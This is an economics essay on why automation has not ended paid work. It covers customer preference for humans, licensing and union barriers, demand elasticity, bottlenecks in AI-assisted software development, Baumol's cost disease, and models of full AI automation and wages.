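In the same year Xueming Luo and colleagues published an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from either a chatbot or a person. Customers who did not know they were talking to a chatbot bought as often as those who spoke to skilled salespeople. When the chatbot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. These customers ended the call before hearing most of the conversation, so its quality can't explain the drop. A firm in this position either pays people to make the calls or hides the fact that the caller is a chatbot, and laws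 that require disclosure prevent it from hiding this.

Customers sometimes pay extra to avoid a person. The price-comparison company Obi found that an average ride in San Francisco in the spring of 2025 cost $20.43 with Waymo's driverless taxis and $15.58 with Uber. Passengers may have paid part of the difference for novelty or the quality of the cars, but many evidently did not mind having no driver.

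#### How lifts lost their operators

Push-button lifts were on sale by the 1890s, but most large buildings kept lift operators for another half-century. Many passengers were afraid to ride without one. In September 1945 New York's operators and other building staff went on strike, and office workers who could not face the stairs stayed at home. The strike gave building owners a strong reason to do without operators, and manufacturers added telephones, stop buttons and recorded voices to reassure passengers.

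By the 1970s few lift operators were left. The economist James Bessen traced about 270 occupations from the 1950 US census and found that automation had eliminated only this one. Operators had kept their jobs partly because passengers feared automatic lifts and partly because early automatic controls handled crowds in tall buildings badly. The fear faded after a few years of uneventful rides.

Lift passengers wanted a safe trip to the right floor, and they stopped caring about the operator once a machine provided it. The preference for human clergy is likely to last longer, because a person who shares the faith is a large part of what a congregation wants. The preference for human therapists may or may not last, because some clients want another person to understand them, while others mainly want to feel better and might come to trust a program that helps.

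### Safety, incumbents and the number of jobs covered

Defenders say these barriers protect the public, while critics say they protect people who already have the jobs. Breast screening provides the best evidence for caution. The FDA approved an early kind of detection software for mammograms in 1998 after good results in trials, and by 2010 radiologists used it for about 74 per cent of US mammograms. In a study of 43 clinics described by Mousa, the seven that adopted the software performed 20 per cent more biopsies but found no more cancer than before. Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, began paying radiologists extra to use the software in 2001 and did not stop until 2018.

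A rule that protects safety should name a standard that a machine could meet. The approvals for IDx-DR and Vara do this, and radiologists will lose work as better programs qualify. The dockworkers' ban on AI for clerical work and New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol name no such standard, so both look much more like protection for incumbents. The dockworkers' union makes little effort to hide this, and its members pay it to protect their jobs. The two-person rule for trains falls in between, because the regulator gave safety reasons but had little data to support them.

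The strongest barriers cover a small part of the workforce. The table uses job counts for May 2025 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), except for radiologists and dockworkers, and compares them with a total of roughly 155 million US jobs:

| Group | Jobs | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers, from preschool to secondary school | 4,373,000 | 2.8% |
| Lawyers | 755,000 | 0.5% |
| Therapists, mental health counsellors and clinical psychologists | 635,000 | 0.4% |
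| Clergy | 57,000 | 0.04% |
| Radiologists | 38,000 | 0.02% |
| Dockworkers under the 2025 contract | 24,000 | 0.02% |

These groups make up slightly less than 4 per cent of jobs. Nurses, other doctors and childcare workers would bring the total to about 7 per cent. This rough count leaves out the self-employed, as well as waiters, hairdressers and others whose customers may prefer a person without insisting on one.

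The number is much larger if it includes everyone with an occupational licence, about a fifth of American workers, and everyone covered by a union contract, about a tenth. But most licences only determine who may do a job and leave those people free to use machines, and most union contracts have nothing like the dockworkers' limits. Even in the protected occupations, the barrier often covers only some of the tasks. For example, a lawyer has to appear in court and sign documents, but a program may draft them.

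For more than nine in ten American jobs, no law, contract or firm moral objection clearly requires a person to do the work. Such barriers can preserve an occupation for decades, as they did for firemen on diesel trains, but they cover too few jobs to be a main reason people are still paid to do most work.

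## Why cheaper production often creates more work

No law or custom protected most of the work that machines have taken over, yet many industries that automated went on to hire more people. In the invoice office example, the clerks' total hours depended on how many invoices came in. Automation can itself raise that number by making the product cheaper.

### How much sales have to grow

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose labour is an industry's only cost, wages do not change, and competition makes firms pass on everything they save. The price is then proportional to the labour in each unit, and everything customers spend goes to wages. Employment therefore rises or falls with customers' total spending. A price cut raises that spending if the elasticity is above one, because the extra sales then outweigh the lower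 price.

Let *a* be the new labour per unit as a fraction of the old, and *ε* the elasticity. The price falls to *a* times its old level, and sales change to *a*^(−*ε*) times theirs. Employment is labour per unit times sales, so:

new employment ÷ old employment = *a* × *a*^(−*ε*) = *a*^(1 − *ε*)

If machines halve the labour per unit, *a* is 0.5. With every old level set at 100:

| Elasticity | Price | Sales | Employment |
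|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50 | 283 | 141 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 141 | 71 |

Sales grow so much in the first row because the formula treats the halving as a long series of small price cuts, each of which adds to sales that have already grown.

Most industries need an elasticity of demand well above one to keep all their workers, because machines cost money. Suppose a machine costs 80 cents for every dollar of wages it saves. Halving the labour per unit then lowers the price by only 10 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales grow by 17 per cent and employment falls to 59 per cent of its old level. Keeping every job would require an elasticity of about 6.6. Some of the lost work would, however, go to the people who build and repair the machines. Prices also fall less where materials make up much of the cost, or where a firm without competitors keeps the savings as profit. A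 machine that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces therefore threatens employment in their industry more than one that is far cheaper.

### Weaving

Over the nineteenth century, machines took over more than 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs increased, according to *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016). Each yard then took less than a fiftieth of the labour it had before, so mills had to sell more than fifty times as much cloth to employ more weavers.

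Population growth helped raise sales of factory cloth, as did lower prices. The US population grew about fourteenfold between 1800 and 1900, so sales per person had to rise only about three and a half times for total sales to rise about fiftyfold. Factory cloth also replaced cloth that families had woven at home. But Bessen thinks demand was highly elastic as well, which is plausible because most people owned few clothes and wanted more.

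In a later paper, Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, used two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. Automation at first went along with job growth in these industries, and later with job losses. He attributes the change to demand, which became satiated. Someone with one shirt may buy two more when the price halves, while someone with a full wardrobe may buy none. These invented figures show how employment can rise and then fall while productivity doubles at every step:

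| Labour per yard | Yards sold | Weavers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 300 | 150 |
| 1/4 | 600 | 150 |
| 1/8 | 900 | 113 |
| 1/16 | 990 | 62 |

Imports also took sales from American mills in the later decades, so satiation does not explain all the lost textile jobs. Bessen's explanation is hard to use for forecasting. A mill owner in the second row cannot tell from past sales that demand will flatten two steps later. The same uncertainty applies to software and legal advice today, because nobody has seen how much of either people would buy at a tenth of the price.

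### Bank tellers

American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and had about 400,000 by 2010. Drawing on Bessen's research, Autor reports that the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 to about 550,000 between 1980 and 2010.

Cash machines took over much of the cash handling at banks, and between 1988 and 2004 the average branch lost over a third of its tellers. This made branches cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 per cent. With two-thirds as many tellers per branch and 1.4 times as many branches, total teller employment would be about 93 per cent of its old level, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. The remaining tellers spent more of their time selling credit cards, loans and other services.

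Banks opened the new branches partly because of cash machines and partly because deregulation in the same period allowed them to open more. The number of tellers grew more slowly than total employment, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce.

The share of bank customers who used branches as their main way of banking fell from 36 per cent in 2007 to 9 per cent in 2025, according to a commentary by Vanguard's chief economist in Fortune (2026). He points out that cash machines automated a task, whereas mobile banking largely removed the need to visit the bank. The Richmond Fed reports that the number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and had fallen by roughly 20,000 by 2023.

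The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* puts teller employment at 339,200 in 2025, almost 40 per cent below Autor's figure for 2010, and projects a further 13 per cent fall by 2035. Branches have closed more slowly than teller jobs have disappeared, so the typical branch probably has fewer tellers too. The bureau expects this to continue as video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several branches.

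After ATMs made bank branches cheaper to run, teller employment grew as long as customers still wanted branches. The growth ended when another technology gave customers a substitute. Economists have often cited tellers as proof that automation need not destroy jobs, but the case supports that claim only while demand for the service lasts.

### Food, and the money people save on it

Demand for food is inelastic, because people who can already eat enough buy little more when it gets cheaper. According to the National Commission's post-war figures, productivity on American farms grew about four times as fast as output, and output grew slightly more slowly than the population. So Americans had no more farm produce per person than before, and farms needed far fewer people to supply it.

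As production became cheaper, households spent a larger share of their budgets on things other than food. US government surveys found that families spent about 43 per cent of their budgets on food in 1901 and about 13 per cent in 2002–03.

Suppose a country spends $100 million on food, all of which goes to farmworkers' wages. Machines then halve both the labour needed for each unit of food and its price. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, people buy 41 per cent more food for $71 million, and 29 per cent of farmworkers lose their jobs. If customers spend the remaining $29 million on haircuts and restaurant meals, and all of it goes to wages at the farmworkers' old rate, it pays for as many new jobs as the farms cut. People get more food, haircuts and restaurant meals for the same total hours of work.

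The new jobs can be directly related to the new technology. When cars replaced horses in the 1920s, for example, roadside motels and fast-food restaurants grew up to serve drivers. Jobs can also grow in unrelated services, and Autor mentions cleaning, hairdressing and personal fitness, on which people spend more as they get richer. Better technology in health care has even led people to spend a larger share of their income on it.

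The sum works out neatly because every dollar in the example ends up as wages. If people spent the $29 million on electricity or streamed films instead, most of it would go to the owners of equipment and rights, and fewer jobs would follow, at least until those owners spent their income. If people held on to the money, as they tend to in a recession, total spending would fall until governments or central banks raised it. The displaced farmworkers would also have to move to where the restaurants are and learn the work.

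### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

Some of the money goes to kinds of paid work that did not exist before, such as maintaining wind turbines. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) estimated in *New Frontiers* that about 60 per cent of US workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers.

Autor and colleagues dated new job titles using an index of about 35,000 titles that the Census Bureau updates every decade. People describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and coders use the index to sort the answers into a few hundred occupations. When several people give a title that fits no entry, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The researchers compared each edition with the one before and excluded rewordings such as "software applications developer", because "software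 developer" was already there.

A job title can enter the census index long after people start doing the work. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and as inventors of aeroplanes in the 1910 census, but "airplane designer" was not added to the index until 1950. "Artificial intelligence specialist" was added in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. Restaurants employed people to recommend wine well before then, so some new titles describe old work that has become more common or more specialised.

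#### Why 60 per cent is probably too high

The index doesn't give the number of people with each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that new titles' share of an occupation's workers equals their share of its titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they count 5 per cent of its workers as doing new work. This is probably an overcount, because few people hold a title when it first appears. But the bureau has also left old titles in the index that hardly anyone uses, which lowers the share of new titles and leads to an undercount.

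In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), the same four economists later matched people's confidential written survey answers from 2011 to 2023 to the index one by one. They found that 18.3 per cent of workers had job titles added since 1970, compared with about a third under the older method. Their matching rules tend to class jobs as old, but the gap is still large.

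Nobody has made the same check for every title added since 1940. If the old method overstates the 60 per cent figure by as much, the true share is about a third, which is still about 50 million people. The error is probably smaller for older titles, which have had more time to attract workers, so I would put the share between the two.

#### Where new titles come from

In the 2024 study, Autor and colleagues also compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers perform, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation provides. A 1976 patent for automatic mail processing was classed as automation. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails was classed as augmentation and linked to beauty workers, including nail technicians.

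New job titles appeared mostly in occupations with many augmentation patents, and employment there grew. Automation patents reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. To test whether the patents caused these changes, the researchers used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict patents, and found the same pattern. New titles also multiplied where an ageing or growing population raised demand for an occupation's services, and fewer appeared where Chinese imports reduced that demand. Automation therefore frees people and money for new jobs, but the jobs themselves come from other inventions and from changes in what people want to buy.

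### One occupation out of 271

The Census Bureau rarely deletes old job titles, so its index can't show how much work has disappeared. Bessen instead examined the 271 occupations in the 1950 census and found that automation had eliminated only one, lift operator, by 2010. According to Fox News, he found that another 32, including boarding-house keeper, disappeared because demand for them fell, and five, including telegraph operator, because technology made them obsolete.

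Elastic demand can protect jobs only while each unit still takes some labour. Weavers remained employed in large numbers even when a yard of cloth took only two per cent of the labour it once had. If the looms had needed no workers, higher sales would not have created any weaving jobs.

Bessen's count is good evidence that machines have usually taken over parts of occupations, but it is little help in estimating how many people lost work, because an occupation that shrinks by nine-tenths still counts as surviving. The census still listed telephone operators in 2010, decades after machines had taken over connecting nearly all calls. Telegraph operators also lost their jobs to technology, although Bessen has good reason not to treat the telephone as automation of their work.

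Automation can also move work from one occupation to another. Typesetters used to lay out pages from graphic designers' sketches. Desktop publishing let designers do this themselves, so the number of designers grew and the number of typesetters fell. Bessen found a similar pattern across the economy between 1980 and 2013. At average levels of computer use, an occupation's own use was associated with about 1.7 per cent faster employment growth a year, while use by other workers in the same industry was associated with slower growth. Taken together, the two were associated with employment growth about 0.45 per cent a year faster. Computer use is only a rough measure of automation, since many people use computers for tasks that have not been automated.

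### Do new tasks still keep up?

Economists call the belief that the economy contains a fixed amount of work the "lump of labour", a term David Schloss coined in 1891. The cases above are good reasons to reject that belief, but they do not show that new work must arrive as fast as old work disappears, pay as well, or appear in the towns where robots removed the old jobs. Autor and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that the usual dismissal of the belief is "not as ironclad as it may appear". Demand for labour keeps pace with productivity only if workers' share of national income stays constant, and in the United States that share has fallen by about a tenth since the early 2000s.

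Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have tried to compare the effects of displacement, which reduces demand for labour when machines take over tasks, and new tasks, which increase it. The two effects were equally strong between 1947 and 1987, when total pay per head of population grew by 2.5 per cent a year, according to Gunn's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Between 1987 and 2017 displacement was much stronger and the effect of new tasks much weaker, and growth in pay per head fell to 1.33 per cent a year. In manufacturing, displacement cut demand for labour by about 30 per cent over those three decades, Gunn adds.

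Acemoglu and Restrepo also blame slower productivity growth. They have used the term "so-so technologies" for machines that replace workers but barely lower costs. One example is the machine that costs 80 cents for each dollar of wages it saves. It removes half the labour but leaves customers with little extra money to spend on anything else.

Their estimates are indirect. They start from labour's share of each industry's income, adjust it for changes in wages and the cost of capital, and treat any remaining fall as displacement and any remaining rise as new tasks. If labour's share fell because large firms gained the power to charge more, their method could wrongly attribute the fall to automation. But the patent study supports their finding on displacement. It found that automation reduced demand for the affected occupations more strongly after 1980 than before, without a matching increase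 in the benefit from augmentation. The study describes its measures as too coarse to settle the matter.

The evidence that new work is being created more slowly is weaker. In 1950, 7.2 per cent of workers were in job titles added over the previous two decades, or 3.6 per cent per decade. The recent figure of 18.3 per cent covers about five decades, or 3.7 per cent per decade. Autor and colleagues caution that employment in a new title does not grow evenly over time, so the two rates are only roughly comparable. Together with the other studies, these rates suggest that the balance between new and displaced work has worsened since the 1980s mainly because machines have displaced work faster. Faster displacement can hold down pay without leaving people jobless, and the OECD's employment rate still reached its present high level. The past is less reassuring about machines that could also do most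 new tasks as soon as those tasks appeared.

New work tends to pay slightly better. In the recent survey data, people with new job titles earned about 1.8 per cent more than similar people in the same occupation, industry and county. The gap was 4.7 per cent for titles added since 2000 and close to zero for titles from the 1970s, perhaps because more people had since learned the skills those older jobs required.

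People who lose their jobs to machines are often not the ones who get this work. It goes to workers who are younger and better educated than others, even within the same occupation. Liu, Schmidt and Seegmiller (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, likewise found that twentieth-century technology consistently raised demand for occupations that need more education. Until 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices at middling pay, so a farmworker's daughter could become a typist. Since then, it has been mostly in the professions and, for people without a degree, in low-paid personal and health services. A displaced accounts clerk may therefore find plenty of vacancies, but few that she is qualified for and that match her old salary.

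## How the tasks left to people limit what automation can replace

People can also keep working because machines take over only part of a job. In the invoice office, checking took half of the clerks' time, so a program that did all of it doubled the number of invoices they could handle per hour. A better checking program could not raise that number further, because the rest of the work takes as long as before.

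More generally, if a tool makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, output per hour rises by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

| Share of working time affected | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. Beyond a certain point, making a tool faster adds little to output. In the first row, making the tool instant instead of ten times as fast raises output by only a tenth. Extending the tool to more of the job raises output far more, and automating the last few tasks raises it most.

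### Jobs in which every step has to work

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. In his model a product has value only if every step goes right, so the steps' success rates multiply. If a report takes ten steps and each goes right 95 per cent of the time, only about 60 per cent of reports are usable. Raising the rate to 99 per cent per step makes about 90 per cent of them usable.

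Better machines can therefore make a person's step more valuable. Suppose a person does one of the ten steps, and training would raise her success rate from 95 to 99 per cent. If each of the other nine steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the training yields 2.5 more usable reports per hundred. If machines do those nine steps and each succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the same training yields 4 more. Autor used Kremer's model in 2015 to argue that automating some tasks generally raises the value of the rest.

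Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's limited time to the model. Suppose a worker divides an eight-hour day equally among four tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time she gives it, and two hours produce a quality of 1. Output is the four qualities multiplied together, so it starts at 1. When a program takes over a task, it works at a fixed quality, and she divides her eight hours among the tasks that remain:

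| Tasks automated | Hours per remaining task | Output, program quality 0.5 | Output, program quality 0.8 | Output, program quality 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.19 | 1.90 | 2.84 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 2.56 | 5.76 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.50 | 2.05 | 6.91 |
| 4 | none | 0.06 | 0.41 | 2.07 |

When a program with a quality of 0.8 takes over two tasks, output more than doubles even though the program is worse at them than the worker was, because she has twice as long for each remaining task. If it took over a third task, output would fall, so the effect of automating one task depends on which others the firm automates. Exposure scores don't capture this because they assess each task separately and add up the results. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such scores overstate displacement where tasks are complements, meaning that doing one well makes the others more valuable.

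The worker's pay can rise too, though by less if many other people could do the remaining tasks. But the example depends heavily on the assumption that twice the time gives twice the quality. A clerk who already settles disputes properly may not do it much better with more time. If the extra time added nothing, handing two tasks to the 0.8 program would cut output to 0.64. The firm would also need fewer workers if customers did not want the extra output.

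The protection can also end abruptly. In the last column, the firm produces 6.91 with the worker and 2.07 without her, so it will drop her if the difference is worth less than her pay. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on Alex Imas's Substack, gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. This looks like a poor investment if the firm still needs a person for 19 other tasks, but a much better one if it is the last task, because the firm then saves the whole salary. The essay therefore concludes that long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly one task, are at greater risk than management consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores.

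One reader of the essay drew a less comforting lesson for office workers: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." Gans and Goldfarb's model gives this some support, because even if programs improve gradually, a firm may have to automate several tasks at once. AT&T, similarly, had to change its telephones and numbers along with its switches.

### More code than finished software

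Software is a good place to look for such bottlenecks because developers leave records at each stage of their work. They write lines of code, save related changes as a "commit", and submit commits to colleagues as a "pull request". Someone normally reviews the pull request before it becomes part of the product. Users get the finished version as a "release".

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, together with data on when they began using AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared what happened next. The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Output for developers who had adopted all three, compared with no AI, was:

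| Stage | Output as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180 per cent, but releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work in the later stages. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. At zero, production needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, while above one, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. They put the elasticity between the output of one stage and human effort in the next at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for people's time.

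With that elasticity, even an unlimited supply of code could raise the next stage's output to at most (1 − *θ*)^(−1/3) times its old level if people's effort stays the same. Here *θ* is the percentage by which the stage's output initially rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1 per cent. The limit is 1.26 times the old level if *θ* is 0.5 and 2.15 times if *θ* is 0.9.

Bottlenecks may not explain all of the drop from 17.3 to 1.3. AI can write long-winded code, and each release may now contain more improvements. But data from four app marketplaces show little sign of a large hidden gain. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, though barely on one marketplace, and total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. Neither dataset provides much information about the software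 that companies write for their own use.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one company that gave its reviewers much more work. In June 2025 its technology chief told the developers to double accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. To account for company-wide trends, they also tracked colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

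Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. A cautious estimate by He and colleagues is that AI use accounts for a 46 per cent rise. Only about 12 per cent came when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest came with continued use. Developers chose how much to use the tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They had a target to meet, but they do not seem to have met it by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

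The company's number of pull requests roughly tripled, but its number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to review. People reviewed more, but the company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI programs. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests a month as before and approved about twice as many without comment, so the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

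Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, or the harm from code that nobody has read carefully may take longer to appear. Either way, a firm can sometimes get past a human bottleneck by giving the step to a machine or doing less of it. An elasticity measured today may therefore understate what firms can do once they change how they work. The company doubled its pull requests, where Demirer and colleagues also found large gains, but this does not show that customers received twice as much useful software.

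### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen noticed a similar problem in the performing arts. A string quartet still takes four players as long to perform as it did in Beethoven's time. Yet musicians' pay must rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or fewer people will become musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, although the cause is progress in other industries.

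Suppose an economy has 100 workers, all on the same wage, who make chairs or cut hair. Each can initially make one chair or give one haircut an hour, and customers always want equal numbers of both. Machines then make chair workers more productive:

| Chairs per worker per hour | Chair makers | Hairdressers | Hourly output of each product | Price of a haircut, in chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
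| 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 4 |
| 16 | 6 | 94 | 94 | 16 |

The first doubling of chair-making productivity raises output by a third, the second by a fifth, and each later one by less. Even if chairs needed no labour, the economy could produce only 100 chairs and 100 haircuts, twice what it started with. Nobody loses out in this example, since an hour's pay still buys one haircut and many more chairs. But nearly all the work and spending ends up in haircutting, which machines have not changed.

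### Growth and the slowest tasks

The example depends on customers refusing to replace haircuts with chairs. Suppose a haircut doubles in price compared with a chair. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, people buy 29 per cent fewer haircuts for each chair they buy, so spending on haircuts rises by 41 per cent relative to spending on chairs. With an elasticity of 2, they buy 75 per cent fewer, and relative spending on haircuts halves. Spending shifts towards the slow industry only when the elasticity is below one. (The price elasticity of demand, by contrast, concerns the sales of a single product.)

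Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model the economy needs many tasks, machines do some of them and people do the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, *σ*, is below one, the tasks left to people limit output however many machines there are. Starting from an economy in which people do everything, automating a share *β* of the tasks can multiply output by at most:

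(1 ÷ (1 − *β*))^(1 ÷ (1 − *σ*))

| Share of tasks automated | Limit if *σ* = 0 | Limit if *σ* = 0.25 | Limit if *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 22 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 464 | 10,000 |

The column for zero matches the limit for a single job. The other columns show that bottlenecks do not rule out enormous growth. If tasks are only moderately hard to substitute and machines do 99 per cent of them, output could rise ten-thousandfold before reaching the limit. Actual growth could be much slower because building enough machines would take time.

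Automation also has two opposite effects on labour's share of income when tasks are poor substitutes for one another. That share falls as machines take over more tasks, but rises as the tasks they already do become cheaper and take up less of total spending. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that these effects can balance if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Output and wages then keep growing together.

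That balance may not hold. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data make machines better at the tasks they already do and let them take on new ones. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the model predicts that the spread to new tasks outweighs the effect of falling prices, so the owners of machines receive a growing share of income. If the stock of machines can also grow, output in the model explodes while wages stagnate in the long run.

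William Nordhaus looked for evidence on substitution in American data. In *Baumol's Diseases*, which covers industries from 1948 to 2001, he found that prices rose faster in industries with slow productivity growth, and that the shift towards those industries slowed productivity growth overall. He later tested whether computing was about to cause runaway growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* If information products could easily replace other things, people should spend a growing share of their money on the products whose prices fall fastest. He found no general shift in spending towards those products. Some other measures, such as capital's share of income, were changing in the direction expected before runaway growth, but too slowly for it to be near.

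Nordhaus's results are good evidence that substitution between products was limited in the past, but weaker evidence about present AI, partly because his data predate it. A robot hairdresser would make the price of haircuts fall without making people any more willing to accept chairs instead of haircuts. The bottleneck would then move to another product that still needed human labor, if any remained.

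### Comparative advantage when machines can do everything

Even if machines were better at every task, people could still find paid work as long as machines were scarce. Suppose a robot can write 100 reports or tidy ten gardens in an hour, and a person can write one report or tidy one garden. The robot gives up ten reports for each garden it tidies, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in gardening, an idea David Ricardo made famous in 1817, and total output is higher if the robot writes while the person gardens.

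But comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage a person can live on. If a robot needs six minutes for a garden that takes a gardener an hour, nobody will pay her more for that hour than the price of six minutes of robot time. When a robot costs $300 an hour, she can earn up to $30 an hour. If robots become plentiful and the price falls to $5, she can earn at most 50 cents an hour, which is too little to live on, even though her comparative advantage is the same as before.

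Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, describe the cost of a machine as a ceiling on the wage for the same work. They call labour economically redundant once the machines that can replace it cost less than keeping a person alive. Cheap robots would also make many goods cheaper, so the same money might buy more than it does now. But food and housing need land, and power stations and data centres would compete for it.

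### Restrepo's model of complete automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens if computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. He uses "bottleneck work" for work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as energy production, and "supplementary work" for the rest, such as hospitality.

In the model, computers end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. If people alone did this work, their limited number would hold back growth, and the price of the work would rise until it was worth using computers too. Some supplementary work may stay with people permanently because it pays too little to justify the computing power.

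Pay then depends on how much computing power a worker saves. Suppose 100 workers can each do what 10 units of computing power can do, and each unit produces $6,000 of output a year:

| Units of computing power | Pay per worker | Total output | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $60,000 | $12 million | 50% |
| 9,000 | $60,000 | $60 million | 10% |
| 99,000 | $60,000 | $600 million | 1% |

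Output grows fiftyfold while pay stays the same. Workers whose supplementary work is not worth automating earn less than the computing power to replace them would cost.

Computing power is still scarce by this standard. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at 10^21 operations a second and that of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. All those computers would equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains, and computing capacity would have to double another 16 to 23 times to match eight billion people. The comparison is very rough, because a program may need far less or far more computing than a brain, depending on the work.

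Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before such AI existed. Workers could always set up a zone without it and produce as they used to, so competing employers would have to offer them at least as much. But people who are paid more because no machine has their skill would lose that premium once a program could do the last of their tasks. Their wages would adjust gradually if computing power were scarce at that point, but could drop overnight if it were plentiful and only the software had been missing.

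In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers' gains are assured. They point out that his comparison starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's is already partly automated. Going from partial to full automation could lower pay even if going from none to full would raise it. A zone without AI would also have to outbid the AI economy for land and minerals. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if such resources are scarce, though he expects AI to help expand their supply.

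Thompson and colleagues also question whether computers could replace athletes, since human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. This is a good objection to the claim that computers can do everything, but it may not protect many jobs. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labour's share of income will probably approach zero. It notes that the share could instead stay higher only because of a few top entertainers. Ordinary workers would gain little from that.

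They also object that computing power may not keep growing fast enough. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to reach the same physical limits. Slower growth in computing power would keep people's work valuable for longer but would not change the model's long-run outcome.

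### A fall in wages before full automation

Wages can collapse even while some tasks still need people. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation, which gives machines more tasks, and investment, which provides more machines. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and machines that can do the work of 300, and it needs every task in equal amounts. When machines can do 60 per cent of the tasks, there are more than enough machines for those tasks but too few people for the rest, so labour is scarce and well paid.

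Now suppose software improves until machines can do 90 per cent of the tasks, but the number of machines stays the same. The remaining tasks need only 40 workers. The other 60 have to do work that machines can also do, so their pay falls to what a machine earns for the same output. The 40 doing the remaining tasks cannot earn much more, because the others would take their jobs for less. Labour becomes scarce again only when there are enough machines to do the work of more than 900 people.

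Korinek and Suh simulate four paths:

| Path of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| A constant share of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising |
| All tasks within 20 years | They rise, then collapse before the end |
| All tasks within 5 years | They collapse as full automation approaches |
| A burst, followed by many hard tasks | They fall, then recover as machines accumulate |

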